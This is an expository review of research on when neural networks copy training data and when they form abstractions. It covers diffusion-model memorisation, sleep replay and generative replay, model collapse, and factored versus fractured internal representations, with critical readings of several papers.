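A large enough network will eventually copy its training examples if it is trained for long enough. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained networks with about 500 million adjustable numbers on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. They counted a generated picture as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. The networks produced new pictures at first, then began copying after a training time roughly proportional to the size of the training set. By the end of training, networks trained on the smaller sets produced only copies, while about 1% of the pictures from the network trained on the largest set were copies. Text models behaved the same way.

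In another experiment, the researchers trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Given the same starting noise, the networks produced nearly identical faces until copying began, when each drifted towards its own training images. Before then, what they had learned didn't depend on the particular faces in either set, so it can't have been a store of examples.

Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model of learning. The generator learns what the images have in common from every training image, but it learns the pull towards a particular image only from that image. The larger the training set, the smaller that image's share of the training signal. If the delay stayed proportional to the size of the training set at larger scales, copying from a set 1,000 times as large would begin after 1,000 times as much training.

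Marion and Wu think this largely explains why large image generators don't copy most of their training data. They sort explanations for why generators produce new pictures into three kinds: limited capacity, the training procedure, and the design of the network. Buchanan and colleagues' explanation is of the first kind. On artificial data, they accurately predicted the network size at which storing examples gives a lower training error than learning the underlying pattern. The delay in copying is an explanation of the second kind, and the patch theory is of the third.

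How the three interact is unclear, and Marion and Wu show that capacity alone isn't enough to explain it. Enlarging the training set made copying begin later and enlarging the network made it begin earlier, but both changes improved the best pictures. A simple ratio of network size to data can't explain both results. In some runs, the pictures improved, got worse and then improved again, which the researchers couldn't explain and didn't see on a larger collection of photographs. They argue that researchers should now study what a network learns before it starts to copy. That is also when it might form concepts.

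### Which examples get copied first

Repeated images are more likely to be copied, but Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that networks copy some examples early even when every example is unique. They changed the artificial grammar so that some synonyms were much more common than others. The networks copied strings made of common parts earliest, and they memorised common fragments before they reproduced any whole string.

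Just before full copying, the networks also used the most common parts more often than those parts appeared in the training data. The researchers call this blandness "slop". They also found both effects in a model trained on 10,000 photographs of celebrities, estimating rarity from 40 labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". Pictures from this phase favour typical features, as prototypes do, but the network producing them is beginning to memorise.

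Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, seem to find the opposite. In their experiments, networks copied isolated images most and blended images that had many close neighbours. They copied cars and trucks more than planes and ships, which resemble one another because of their plain blue backgrounds. A single network could copy in one region and produce new pictures in another.

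Part of the conflict comes from the measurements. Merger and Goldt measured an image's isolation by its pixel distance to the ten nearest images, so a face with very common features can still count as isolated if its background is unusual. They also measured how often an image was copied, while the other study measured how early. These differences don't fully explain the conflict, because networks copied portraits with hats more than those without, even though hats are uncommon in celebrity portraits. A better test would apply both measures of rarity to the same network throughout its training.

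### Patches and meanings

A mosaic of patches combines familiar parts in a new way, but the parts are pieces of pictures. The learner described earlier has seen red circles and blue squares but never a red square, so none of its training images contains a red corner. A denoiser that only recombines patches would have to build the corner from bits of the edges of red circles, which might pass for corners if the patches are very small. A learner with separate features for colour and shape could make the corner of a blue square red. The two methods can produce similar pictures, but only the second uses "red" as a property that applies to any shape.

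*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* tested this kind of combination directly.

In a 2026 paper, researchers trained models on pictures with four shapes and eight colours, left out some of the 32 combinations, and checked whether the models could produce them. Adding new combinations to the training set helped more than adding pictures of combinations already in it. This fits William James's idea that a property comes to stand out when we meet it in different combinations. But it doesn't prove that the models represent shape and colour separately, because a model that has seen more combinations also has closer examples to borrow from.

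The patch theory shows that convolutional networks can produce endless new pictures of clothes without representing sleeves, legs or how many of each a garment has, so novelty alone is poor evidence of concepts. The networks trained on the artificial grammar provide better evidence, because their internal representations did not vary between synonyms. Networks with attention are an intermediate case. When one of them turns a mosaic into a convincing car, it may be using something like the concept of a car, or only regularities that extend across more of the picture, and we can't tell which from the finished picture.

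## Replay and recombination in sleep and in machines

Brains and some artificial systems reactivate past experience when no new input is arriving, and learn from it. This replay could help them form concepts by repeating examples until their shared features stand out, or by combining examples into new ones.

### Why a slow learner needs a fast one

Suppose a linear network predicts whether an animal flies from two inputs, "is a bird" and "swims". After training on robins, its weights are 1 and 0, so a robin, with inputs (1, 0), gives the correct output of 1. The network then trains on a penguin, with inputs (1, 1) and a correct output of 0. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The network now gives the correct output for a penguin, but its output for a robin has dropped to 0.5.

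If training goes back to the robin, the first weight returns to 1, and another round on the penguin brings the weights to 0.75 and −0.75. Each further round on both birds halves the remaining error, so the weights approach 1 and −1, which are right for both, but only if training keeps returning to the robin.

Larger networks forget in the same way. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, a network's accuracy on one task fell to 52%, no better than chance, after it learned a second. When training alternated between the two tasks, the network learned both. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network's performance on one category dropped sharply while it trained on the next, and that mixing the categories prevented this.

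Examples in everyday life aren't so conveniently mixed, and a child may see penguins on a single afternoon at the zoo. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, proposed that the brain solves this problem with two memory systems. The hippocampus stores each episode quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little. Later it replays the episodes, mixed with ongoing experience, to the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer. The neocortex changes only slightly each time, so changes common to many episodes add up, while details unique to one episode have little effect.

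The theory explains why damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but spares old ones, which the neocortex has already absorbed. Under the theory, the brain has both a store of exemplars and a learner that extracts what they share, so evidence for one needn't count against the other. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found direct evidence of replay. Hippocampal cells that had fired together while rats explored a place tended to fire together again when the rats slept afterwards, though they had not done so in sleep before the exploration.

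Replay also lets a learner return to examples that it met too early. In *A computational account of dreaming*, Zhang (2009) built a system that learned to count peaks in a line from eight examples. It needed one pass if the examples went from simple to complex, but six if they were jumbled. After Zhang added a memory that stored the examples and replayed them at random, one jumbled pass was enough, although the system sometimes needed several simulated dreams. The system was tiny and had many hand-designed parts, but it shows that replay can help even in random order.

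### Whether sleeping brains recombine

In 2010, Anoopum Gupta and colleagues recorded place cells in rats that ran through a maze. Each of these hippocampal neurons fires at a particular spot. Some replayed sequences followed paths the rats had never taken, which is good evidence that the hippocampus can join pieces of known routes. The rats also replayed a distant route more often when they had been using it less. However, the rats were awake and resting, so the study doesn't show that the same happens in dreams.

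The best-known evidence that sleep does more than strengthen memories comes from a puzzle called the number reduction task. *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States* describes how people use two simple rules to transform a string of digits, giving seven responses to reach the solution. Nobody tells them that the last three responses always repeat the previous three in reverse order. The second response is therefore the same as the final one, so anyone who notices the pattern can stop after two responses.

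Ullrich Wagner and colleagues (2004) trained people on the task and tested them again eight hours later. Of those who slept in between, 59% discovered the shortcut, compared with 23% of those who stayed awake. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a tripling of a base rate of about 20%, but Wagner co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support.

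Later results are mixed. *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023) included an attempt to replicate the finding. Four people (18%) found the rule after a night's sleep without noise and none did after staying awake, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with a one-tailed test (p = 0.09). The sleepers did about as well as people who had stayed awake in the earlier research.

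Studies of short naps have produced contradictory results. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux et al., 2021) found that 83% of people who had briefly entered N1, the lightest stage of sleep, discovered the rule. So did 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached N2, the next stage. The insight came after 94 further trials on average, so people didn't wake up with the answer.

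*N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study, registered in advance, that used a different task. Participants judged the direction of moving dots, and at some point the dots' colour began to indicate the correct answer. Among the 68 people analysed, insight was more likely after N2 sleep but not after N1 sleep, the opposite of the earlier result. The different tasks may explain this. Neither study could assign people to a stage of sleep, so those who slept more deeply in the laboratory may have differed from the others in some other way.

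These experiments are also weak evidence for recombination. Their hidden rules hold on every trial, so a learner could find them by repeating what it had seen. Löwe and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which sleep weakens connections throughout the brain, leaving a "cleaner slate". This would be similar to shrinking a network's weights to stop it from fitting irrelevant details, and it wouldn't require the brain to combine memories.

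Penelope Lewis, Günther Knoblich and Gina Poe proposed in 2018 that non-REM and REM sleep have different roles. In their account, the hippocampus replays related memories during non-REM sleep, which strengthens the parts they share and so extracts a rule. In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the hippocampus and neocortex are less closely coordinated, so activity can spread between memories with little in common. Repeated cycles through the night would then combine rules with unexpected links. The nap studies compared only wakefulness, N1 and N2, so they did not test the REM part of this proposal.

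### A network with two kinds of dream

Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2021), in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, built a network with a similar division of labour. One pathway, the encoder, turns a small picture into a list of 256 numbers. Another, the generator, turns such a list back into a picture. Training repeats three phases, none of which uses category labels:

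- While awake, the network encodes real pictures, stores the resulting lists in a simple memory, and learns to reconstruct the pictures. The encoder also learns to label them as coming from outside.
- In non-REM sleep, the memory replays one list at a time. The generator turns it into a picture, random squares blot out parts of the picture, and the encoder learns to recover the original list.
- In REM sleep, the network mixes two stored lists with random noise, and the generator makes a picture from the result. The encoder learns to label this picture as coming from inside, while the generator learns to make pictures that the encoder mistakes for real ones.

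The last phase is adversarial because when one pathway improves, the other does worse. To test the representations, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the category of new pictures from the encoder's 256 numbers.

| Training | Everyday objects, % correct | House numbers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 58 | 79 |
| REM without mixing or noise | 54 | 61 |
| No REM | 46 | 42 |
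| No non-REM | 58 | 73 |
| Waking only | 42 | 42 |

Removing REM did the most damage and left pictures of the same category less well grouped. Removing non-REM made little difference to accuracy on uncovered pictures of objects, but accuracy then fell much faster as the researchers covered more of each picture. The two phases therefore had different effects, although swapping their order did not change the classifier's accuracy.

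One of the paper's own tests undermines its claim that the creative combination of memories is essential. The version "without mixing" also removed the noise, so comparing it with the full version can't show which of the two mattered. When the researchers started REM dreams from noise alone, the representations were about as good as with the full mixture. The network seems to benefit from producing varied pictures and comparing them with real ones, whether or not it makes them out of old memories. Being able to read an object's category from the representations also doesn't show that the network has separate parts for wheels or wings.

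*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess, 2024) uses replay to explain why memories become distorted. In the model, the hippocampus is a modern Hopfield network, a relative of the dense associative memories described earlier. It stores each picture after one exposure. Random activity makes it settle on stored pictures, and a second network learns to compress and reconstruct them. In doing so, it learns what the pictures have in common and uses this to fill in details.

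As recall comes to depend on the second network, remembered pictures become more typical of their category. The model therefore produces something like a prototype from faithful replay, without recombining any memories. The hippocampus needs to keep only the details the second network can't predict.

Spens and Burgess's model also reproduces a familiar memory error. People who study a list such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember "sleep", which wasn't on it. *Sleep smart* reports that people who slept after studying such lists made this mistake more often than people who stayed awake. However, researchers knew about these distortions before Spens and Burgess built their model, so reproducing them supports the model less than a successful new prediction would.

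### Machines that practise on their own output

Engineers first used generated replay to prevent forgetting. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), Hanul Shin and colleagues trained an image generator alongside a classifier. When a new task arrived, the generator produced pictures resembling those of the old tasks, the old classifier labelled them, and the researchers mixed these pictures with the new data. This works like the returning robin in the earlier example, but without storing any old pictures. But nothing corrects the generated pictures, so mistakes in them can carry over from one task to the next.

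DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, uses replay to build new concepts. It learns to write short computer programs that solve problems, such as sorting a list or drawing a figure, by repeating three steps:

1. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve the problems it has been given. A neural network suggests which pieces of code to try first.
2. In the first sleep phase, it looks for pieces that its solutions share and adds the most useful ones to a library. Suppose five solutions contain the same loop of ten symbols. Writing it out each time takes 50 symbols, but storing it once and calling it by name takes only 15.
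3. In the second sleep phase, it assembles random programs from the library and runs them to see what they do. Each result is an invented problem with a known solution, and the neural network trains on these as well as on the real problems already solved.

New library entries can use older ones. On list problems, DreamCoder first learned to find the largest number in a list, then used this to find the nth largest, and then sorted a list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. These entries are clearly discrete abstract parts that a system forms from examples and reuses in new combinations. But they are pieces of code, and the designers supplied both the programming language and the rule that rewards shared pieces. DreamCoder therefore shows that replay can build such parts, but it does not show that an ordinary neural network would form them.

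Language models can practise on their own text too. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write notes on what followed from it, and train on the notes. The model then had to answer questions without seeing the passage, and the researchers rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. It answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after it had learned to write good notes. But when it learned more passages one after another, it forgot earlier ones, as the theory of complementary learning systems would predict.

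The content of the generated text matters as well as the amount. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues trained a model on a small collection of books and articles. Training on the originals didn't help it answer questions about them. They then had another model write about how the people, places and ideas in each document were related, and training on this text raised accuracy from about 39% to 56%. Training on paraphrases helped less. These results fit William James's point about varied examples, although here the variety came from a different model.

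### A bold claim about dreaming and discovery

In *Discovery by Dreaming* (July 2026), Zahn, Evans and Eagleman argue that the main benefit of replay is recombination. They say that combining material from different fields helps a system make discoveries, but rehearsing material from one field does not. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model, with or without texts linking scientific fields. An adapter's rank determines how much it can store.

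For Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, the linking texts raised accuracy, as judged by another model, by 5.6 percentage points, with gains in all five runs. Pairing the material at random raised it by only 1.7 points, which suggests that the links themselves mattered.

This result holds only in a narrow range of conditions. It required rank-256 adapters and 141 training steps. After 170 steps the gain was 1.7 points, which was not statistically reliable, and after 282 steps it had disappeared. Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion weights, showed no measurable benefit. Of two smaller models tested nine times each, the linking texts helped Qwen 2.5 in every run and harmed Mistral in every run.

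Some adapters made the model repeat the same lines over and over. The linking texts reduced this repetition, and Zahn and colleagues attribute about 2.2 of the 5.6 points gained to that reduction. On school mathematics problems, where no model judged the answers, the gain was 14.5 points. But adapters of rank 256 did worse on this test overall than those of rank 128, so the linking texts may have partly repaired damage from the training.

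The paper also lacks the comparison needed to support its main claim. It finds no benefit from rehearsing one field, but it tested this at rank 128, where linking different fields had no reliable benefit either. At rank 256, the only control with a single field used the same training data in both conditions, so the difference had to be zero. The mathematical argument that rehearsal can't help doesn't replace this comparison, because it defines redundancy as what the learner already knows about a field, then sets it equal to what remains uncertain, which is the opposite.

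Two details make it doubtful that the model was recombining ideas. The average gain stayed at 5.5 points when the researchers altered half the words in the linking texts, although the results then varied widely between runs. The largest gains on the main test came from questions that supposedly required the model to transfer knowledge between fields, but the only example printed in the paper is a polite request for help with the word "hi", which does not seem to require such transfer.

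A second system stored scientific findings and used a language model to look for connections between fields. It accepted all five real pairs of fields and at most one of five random pairs, a very small sample. The links it found that scientists already knew about may have come from the model's training text. The researchers acknowledge this and report their failed replications. They found an effect in one model under particular settings, which doesn't establish a general principle about dreams or discovery.

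Zahn and colleagues also cite work by Behrouz and colleagues, who gave language models a "sleep" phase in which the models trained on problems they had generated. Removing the dreaming stage lowered accuracy on a reading test from 46.2% to 36.2%, close to the untrained model's 31.9%. Mixing in randomly chosen components of the network contributed only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from training on the generated problems.

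### When copies replace the originals

If each model trains only on the unfiltered output of the one before, the models get worse, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose one example in a thousand shows a rare breed of dog, and a model that has learned this proportion generates 1,000 examples. The chance that none of them shows the breed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about the breed from those examples, and neither can any later one. A common breed can also decline by chance, but it takes longer to disappear.

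Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also began to make errors that it would almost never have made. Performance declined much less when each generation's training data included a random tenth of the original data.

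Whether old data stays in the training set makes a large difference. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and each new batch of examples adds a random error with variance v. If every batch replaces the last, the errors accumulate, and after k generations the variance is kv, which grows without limit. If each batch joins all the earlier ones instead, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the data and contributes v/k². The total is then

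v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65v. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proved the same limit for a simple prediction problem and found that keeping old data also prevented collapse in language models and image generators. But keeping the original data only limits the damage, and doesn't by itself make the generated examples informative.

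When a model's answers are used to train the next model, a reliable checker can improve the training data. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems correctly, and the checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Then 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the figure would remain 20%.

The successful systems in this section all check what they generate. DreamCoder runs its invented programs to make sure that each solution fits its problem. Zweiger and colleagues reward notes that lead to correct answers, and Deperrois and colleagues' network compares its dreams with real pictures. Image generators that assemble patches without checking the whole picture can produce trousers with three legs.

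However, a filter that keeps whatever looks most typical can speed up collapse, because it removes rare but correct examples along with the mistakes. The rats that replayed their less-used route more often did something closer to the opposite, which might keep rare experiences from being lost.

Some combinations are also harder to check than others. A computer can run an invented program in a fraction of a second, but a learner that imagines an animal with both feathers and fur has to make new observations to find out whether one exists.

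## Networks trained on data whose parts are known

Researchers who generate their own training data know exactly which parts it has. If every picture combines one of ten colours with one of ten shapes, they can check whether a network represents colour and shape separately. They can also leave some combinations out of training and test the network on them later. Photographs and web text don't allow such clean tests, because nobody has a full list of their parts.

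### Five processes behind one symbol

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small random processes side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three outputs and the other two each emitted one of four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations. The researchers gave each combination its own number and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next number in a sequence. The training data did not include any information about the five separate outputs that each number stood for.

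Each process has a hidden state that affects what it emits next, so a good predictor must track how likely each state is. In an example with two simpler processes, each is in state A or B. If the chance of A is 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other, a factored representation needs only those two numbers. A joint representation holds the probabilities of all four combinations, 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, three of which can vary freely because they must add to 1. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones, so the factored representation loses no information.

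A joint representation needs more dimensions than a factored one, and the difference grows quickly with the number of processes. In the experiment, each of the five processes needs two numbers, so a factored representation varies in 10 dimensions, while a joint one varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

To find out whether the transformer had learned a factored or a joint representation, the researchers counted the directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity. A factored representation needs 10 directions by this measure. A joint one needs 135 rather than its full 242, because many of its dimensions vary very little. The network used about 100 directions before training and 11 afterwards. The main network was 120 units wide, too narrow for the joint representation, but networks 480 units wide also factored the data, so limited width doesn't explain the result.

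When the researchers varied one process and held the others fixed, the network's activity changed mainly along two directions, which were nearly at right angles to those for the other processes. This separation began as soon as the network read a symbol. Its learned codes for the 432 symbols varied along about 12 directions, the number needed to encode the five outputs separately.

This test is harder than those in the mathematical work described earlier, where the networks that separated properties had a separate label for each property. In Yang and colleagues' linear model, giving every combination its own name makes the representation less abstract. Every combination had its own name here too, but the sequences supplied the missing information. Two symbols that share an output from one process provide the same evidence about what that process will do next, so a network predicting sequences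 benefits from treating them alike in that respect.

The network has learned separate variables, but their values are graded rather than discrete. Each pair of dimensions holds an estimate of one process's state.

### Factoring when it costs accuracy

Processes that influence one another can still have an exact factored representation, as long as the observed symbol accounts for every link between them. Shai and colleagues tested this with a chain in which each process depended on the outputs of those before it, and the network again settled at about 10 dimensions.

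They then made exact factoring impossible by replacing some symbols with random ones. The five outputs in a symbol are now either all genuine or all noise, so uncertainty about one process is linked to uncertainty about the others. Suppose a symbol indicates that two processes are both in state A, and there is an even chance that it is genuine. If it is, both processes are in A. If it isn't, all four combinations of states are equally likely. The chance that both are in A is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each process has a 0.75 chance of being in A, but multiplying these chances gives only 0.5625. A factored representation treats the processes as independent, so it can't capture the fact that their outputs are genuine or random together.

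The networks compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, even when half the symbols were noise. They stayed close to that number when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into more dimensions and their predictions improved.

Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias, a built-in preference for factored representations. They explain that the factored version already predicts fairly well with few dimensions, and that representing the links between processes only removes the remaining error. This resembles the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, which learn the strongest distinctions first. The output layer may also help, because it adds up scores and then exponentiates them. A sum of five separate scores therefore becomes a product of five probabilities, as independent processes require. If so, early factoring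 may follow from the usual order of learning and the form of the output, without a separate preference for factored representations.

Other designs showed the effect less clearly. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, needed about 10 dimensions, but one twice as wide needed about 16.

The training data also included every combination, so the experiment shows that a transformer can discover unlabelled parts, but not whether it can handle combinations absent from its training data.

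### Leaving combinations out

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested image networks on unseen combinations of properties. They chose two properties, such as digit and colour, and arranged their values in a grid, with one combination in each cell. They trained a network on pictures from some cells and tested whether it could name both properties in pictures from the others. Every digit and every colour appeared in training, each in the same number of combinations.

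In the basic test, each property had three values, and the network saw each value in two of its three possible combinations. It was almost always right about the combinations it had seen. On the others, accuracy fell by 27% to 95%. Recognition of coloured digits, for example, fell by about 78%. The drop differed between properties, and in every collection of pictures, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3% to 17%.

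A shortcut could explain this. If the training pictures include no green sevens, green is good evidence that a digit isn't a seven, and a network that relies on this will get a green seven wrong. The researchers also used the test results to choose the point in training when each network did best. This biases the scores in the networks' favor, which makes their failures more convincing.

Training on up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations helped little, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. But in this test each value appeared in only one combination. If every seven is red and every red digit is a seven, the pictures give no way to tell which answer should depend on colour and which on shape, and adding more of them would not help. A fairer version used photographs of real objects, with each value in two combinations out of three, and more pictures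 brought no improvement there either.

Training on more varied combinations helped. With ten digits and ten colours, a network trained on 40% of the combinations was right about unseen ones 66% of the time. A network trained on 80% of the combinations, with the same total of 60,000 pictures, was right 95% of the time.

The researchers then examined the representations of networks trained on different shares of the grid. They measured how closely a sum of one vector for each property value, such as "red" plus "seven", matched each representation. If the match is perfect, the representation is linear and factored, and each property has an abstraction score of 1. They also trained new classifiers on the networks' representations of all the combinations, to test whether the representations contained the information at all.

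| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of new classifiers trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure of the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | about chance | mixed |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% | partly additive |
| Over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most collections | mostly additive |

In the middle row, the network has all the information about both properties but can't use it reliably for new combinations. Being able to read "red" from a representation is therefore weak evidence that the network can use red in new combinations.

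The additive structure may be why the networks in the last row succeed, but the experiment doesn't prove this. The researchers changed the variety of the data, and both the structure and the accuracy improved. As with the image generators, training on more combinations also gives a network examples closer to the test cases to draw on.

### Why two combinations can be enough

Uselis and colleagues also proved that a network with a perfectly additive representation needs very few combinations. As in the earlier example of the red square, an observer can work out the position of an unseen combination from three others:

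red triangle = red square − blue square + blue triangle

If each colour and each shape appears in two combinations, and the combinations link them all in one loop, steps like this lead to every missing combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations are enough to locate the other 80.

The 20 combinations determine the colour and shape vectors only up to a shared shift, since adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector changes none of the sums. The claim in the proof that each vector is unique is therefore not strictly correct, but the shift does not affect the positions of the missing combinations. The classifier also needs the vectors for different values to point in sufficiently different directions, which is impossible when there are too many values for the size of the representation.

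The theorem requires far fewer combinations than the experiments did because it assumes that the representation is already additive, including for combinations the observer hasn't seen. Two combinations per value are enough to use such a representation, but networks had to train on most of the grid to form one. When the researchers applied the two-combination method to large pretrained image networks, it identified some properties with over 90% accuracy and others much less accurately.

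### Learning "same" and "different"

Colour and shape are properties of a single object, but some concepts, such as "same", are relations between objects. Two cups can be the same, and so can two stars. A network that has learned "same" as a concept should apply it to objects it has never seen.

If each object is a single number, a network can use two units to test whether objects x and y are the same. One unit computes x − y, the other computes y − x, and both change negative results to zero. The sum of their outputs is zero when the objects match and positive when they differ, whatever the objects are. Another network might memorise which pairs count as the same. Both networks could classify every training pair correctly, but only the first could classify pairs containing new objects.

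William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, argue that the outcome depends on how much training changes a network's internal features. In rich learning, the features change a lot, and the network learns the relation from fewer examples and ignores irrelevant details of the objects. In lazy learning, the features hardly change, and training mostly adjusts how the network uses them. The network remains sensitive to irrelevant details and needs nearly exhaustive training. Tong and Pehlevan derived this for simple networks and found the same pattern in experiments with images. So variety in the data is not the only influence. Small starting weights usually encourage rich learning, and they also kept abstraction scores high for longer in Yang and colleagues' model.

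### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can produce the right output for every possible input and still be disorganised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. The researchers could also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

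Two networks draw skulls that look identical. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The program then made altered copies of the networks that drew those pictures, sometimes adding units. No one gave the program the goal of drawing a skull. For the other network, the researchers kept the same arrangement of layers, started from random weights, and used gradient descent to match the skull pixel by pixel.

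The hidden units of the evolved and trained networks differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through later ones, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two halves of the image match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas changing one in the trained network warps the whole picture.

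Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network encode a single regularity, here the symmetry of the face, and entangled because unrelated features are mixed. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They suspect that conventional training usually produces fractured entangled representations, and that these limit how well a network can generalise or learn new things.

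The researchers found the same disorder when they tested whether the trained network was orderly along directions that combine several units. They looked at the main directions of its activity and at random changes to many weights at once. They also found the disorder in networks that use ReLU throughout and for two other Picbreeder images. They selected the weight changes shown in the paper, but published the full set.

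The comparison is still uneven. Picbreeder's visitors favoured networks whose small changes produced attractive new pictures, so they indirectly selected for orderly internal structure. The trained network was rewarded only for matching one picture. It is also not clear that gradient descent is at fault. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm was given a fixed target picture and produced larger, more complicated networks than the originals. Aiming at a single fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method.

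### Forgetting and an added training objective

Two follow-ups tested whether the internal difference has practical consequences. Their authors include some of the same researchers, so they are not independent checks.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) starts with the function |x|, which turns negative numbers into positive ones. One network can compute it as k|x| with k = 1, so a single weight controls the slope on both sides of zero. Another can compute it as 2r − x, where r equals x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. Suppose each network then trains only on positive inputs until the slope there is 2. In the first network, k becomes 2 and both sides change together. In the second, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and gives 2.5r − 0.5x. The slope for positive inputs is now 2, but the size of the slope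 for negative inputs has dropped from 1 to 0.5, although the network trained on none of them.

The researchers repeatedly trained networks on part of the input range, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and then measured the error on the rest of the range. Hand-built networks for |x| and evolved picture networks forgot much less than conventionally trained ones. New networks trained to imitate the unified networks' internal activity also forgot less, which suggests that the representation matters, not just how the networks evolved.

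The benefit appears only if the new examples fit the way the network is already organised, and even then too large a change of slope can break the symmetry. Sharing a weight also helps only if the change applies to both sides. If the slope had changed for positive inputs alone, the k|x| network would now be wrong about all the negative ones. A network with separate weights for the two sides would pass the same test, because training on one side would leave the other untouched, so the test detects entanglement more reliably than fracture.

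In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce orderly representations by gradient descent. They added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. The main network learns both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct, which rewards regular patterns. With this objective, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed hidden patterns that followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

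The researchers also tested a transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Networks often memorise the training problems early and solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. One ordinary run fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. In the fastest version, the added objective cut the typical number of steps by a factor of about 12. The networks in that version, with or without the objective, also used weight decay, which keeps weights small. Without weight decay, the best reduction was more than a hundredfold.

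These figures count only the transformer's training steps, so they don't show how much computing the method saves overall. Activity can also be easy to compress without being factored, since a network that gave every input the same representation would be the easiest to compress. The butterfly is more direct evidence that the method improves organisation, but it is a visual comparison on a simple task. Still, both experiments are evidence against the idea that gradient descent inevitably leads to disorder.

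### Whether the two sides conflict

Shai and colleagues say that transformers tend to factor what they learn, while Kumar and colleagues say that conventional training tends to fracture it. These general claims conflict, but the results behind them are easier to reconcile because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Shai and colleagues | Uselis and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
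|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | sequences built from five processes | pictures covering part of a grid | one picture |
| Combinations left out | none | yes | none |
| Main evidence | number and angles of directions in the activity | accuracy on new combinations, and how well property vectors add up | appearance of hidden units, and effects of changing weights |

The variety of the data could explain much of the disagreement. When five processes combine in hundreds of ways, a network has far less to learn if it learns each process once. A single skull has little repeated structure beyond its two similar halves, and a network with enough units can learn each half separately. The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained on few combinations also failed to separate the properties. Gradient descent may therefore produce factored representations when the data are varied and fractured ones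 when they are not. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but they leave the experiment to future work. A version in which the eyes and mouth varied independently, with some combinations held back from training, would test both sides' claims on the same network.

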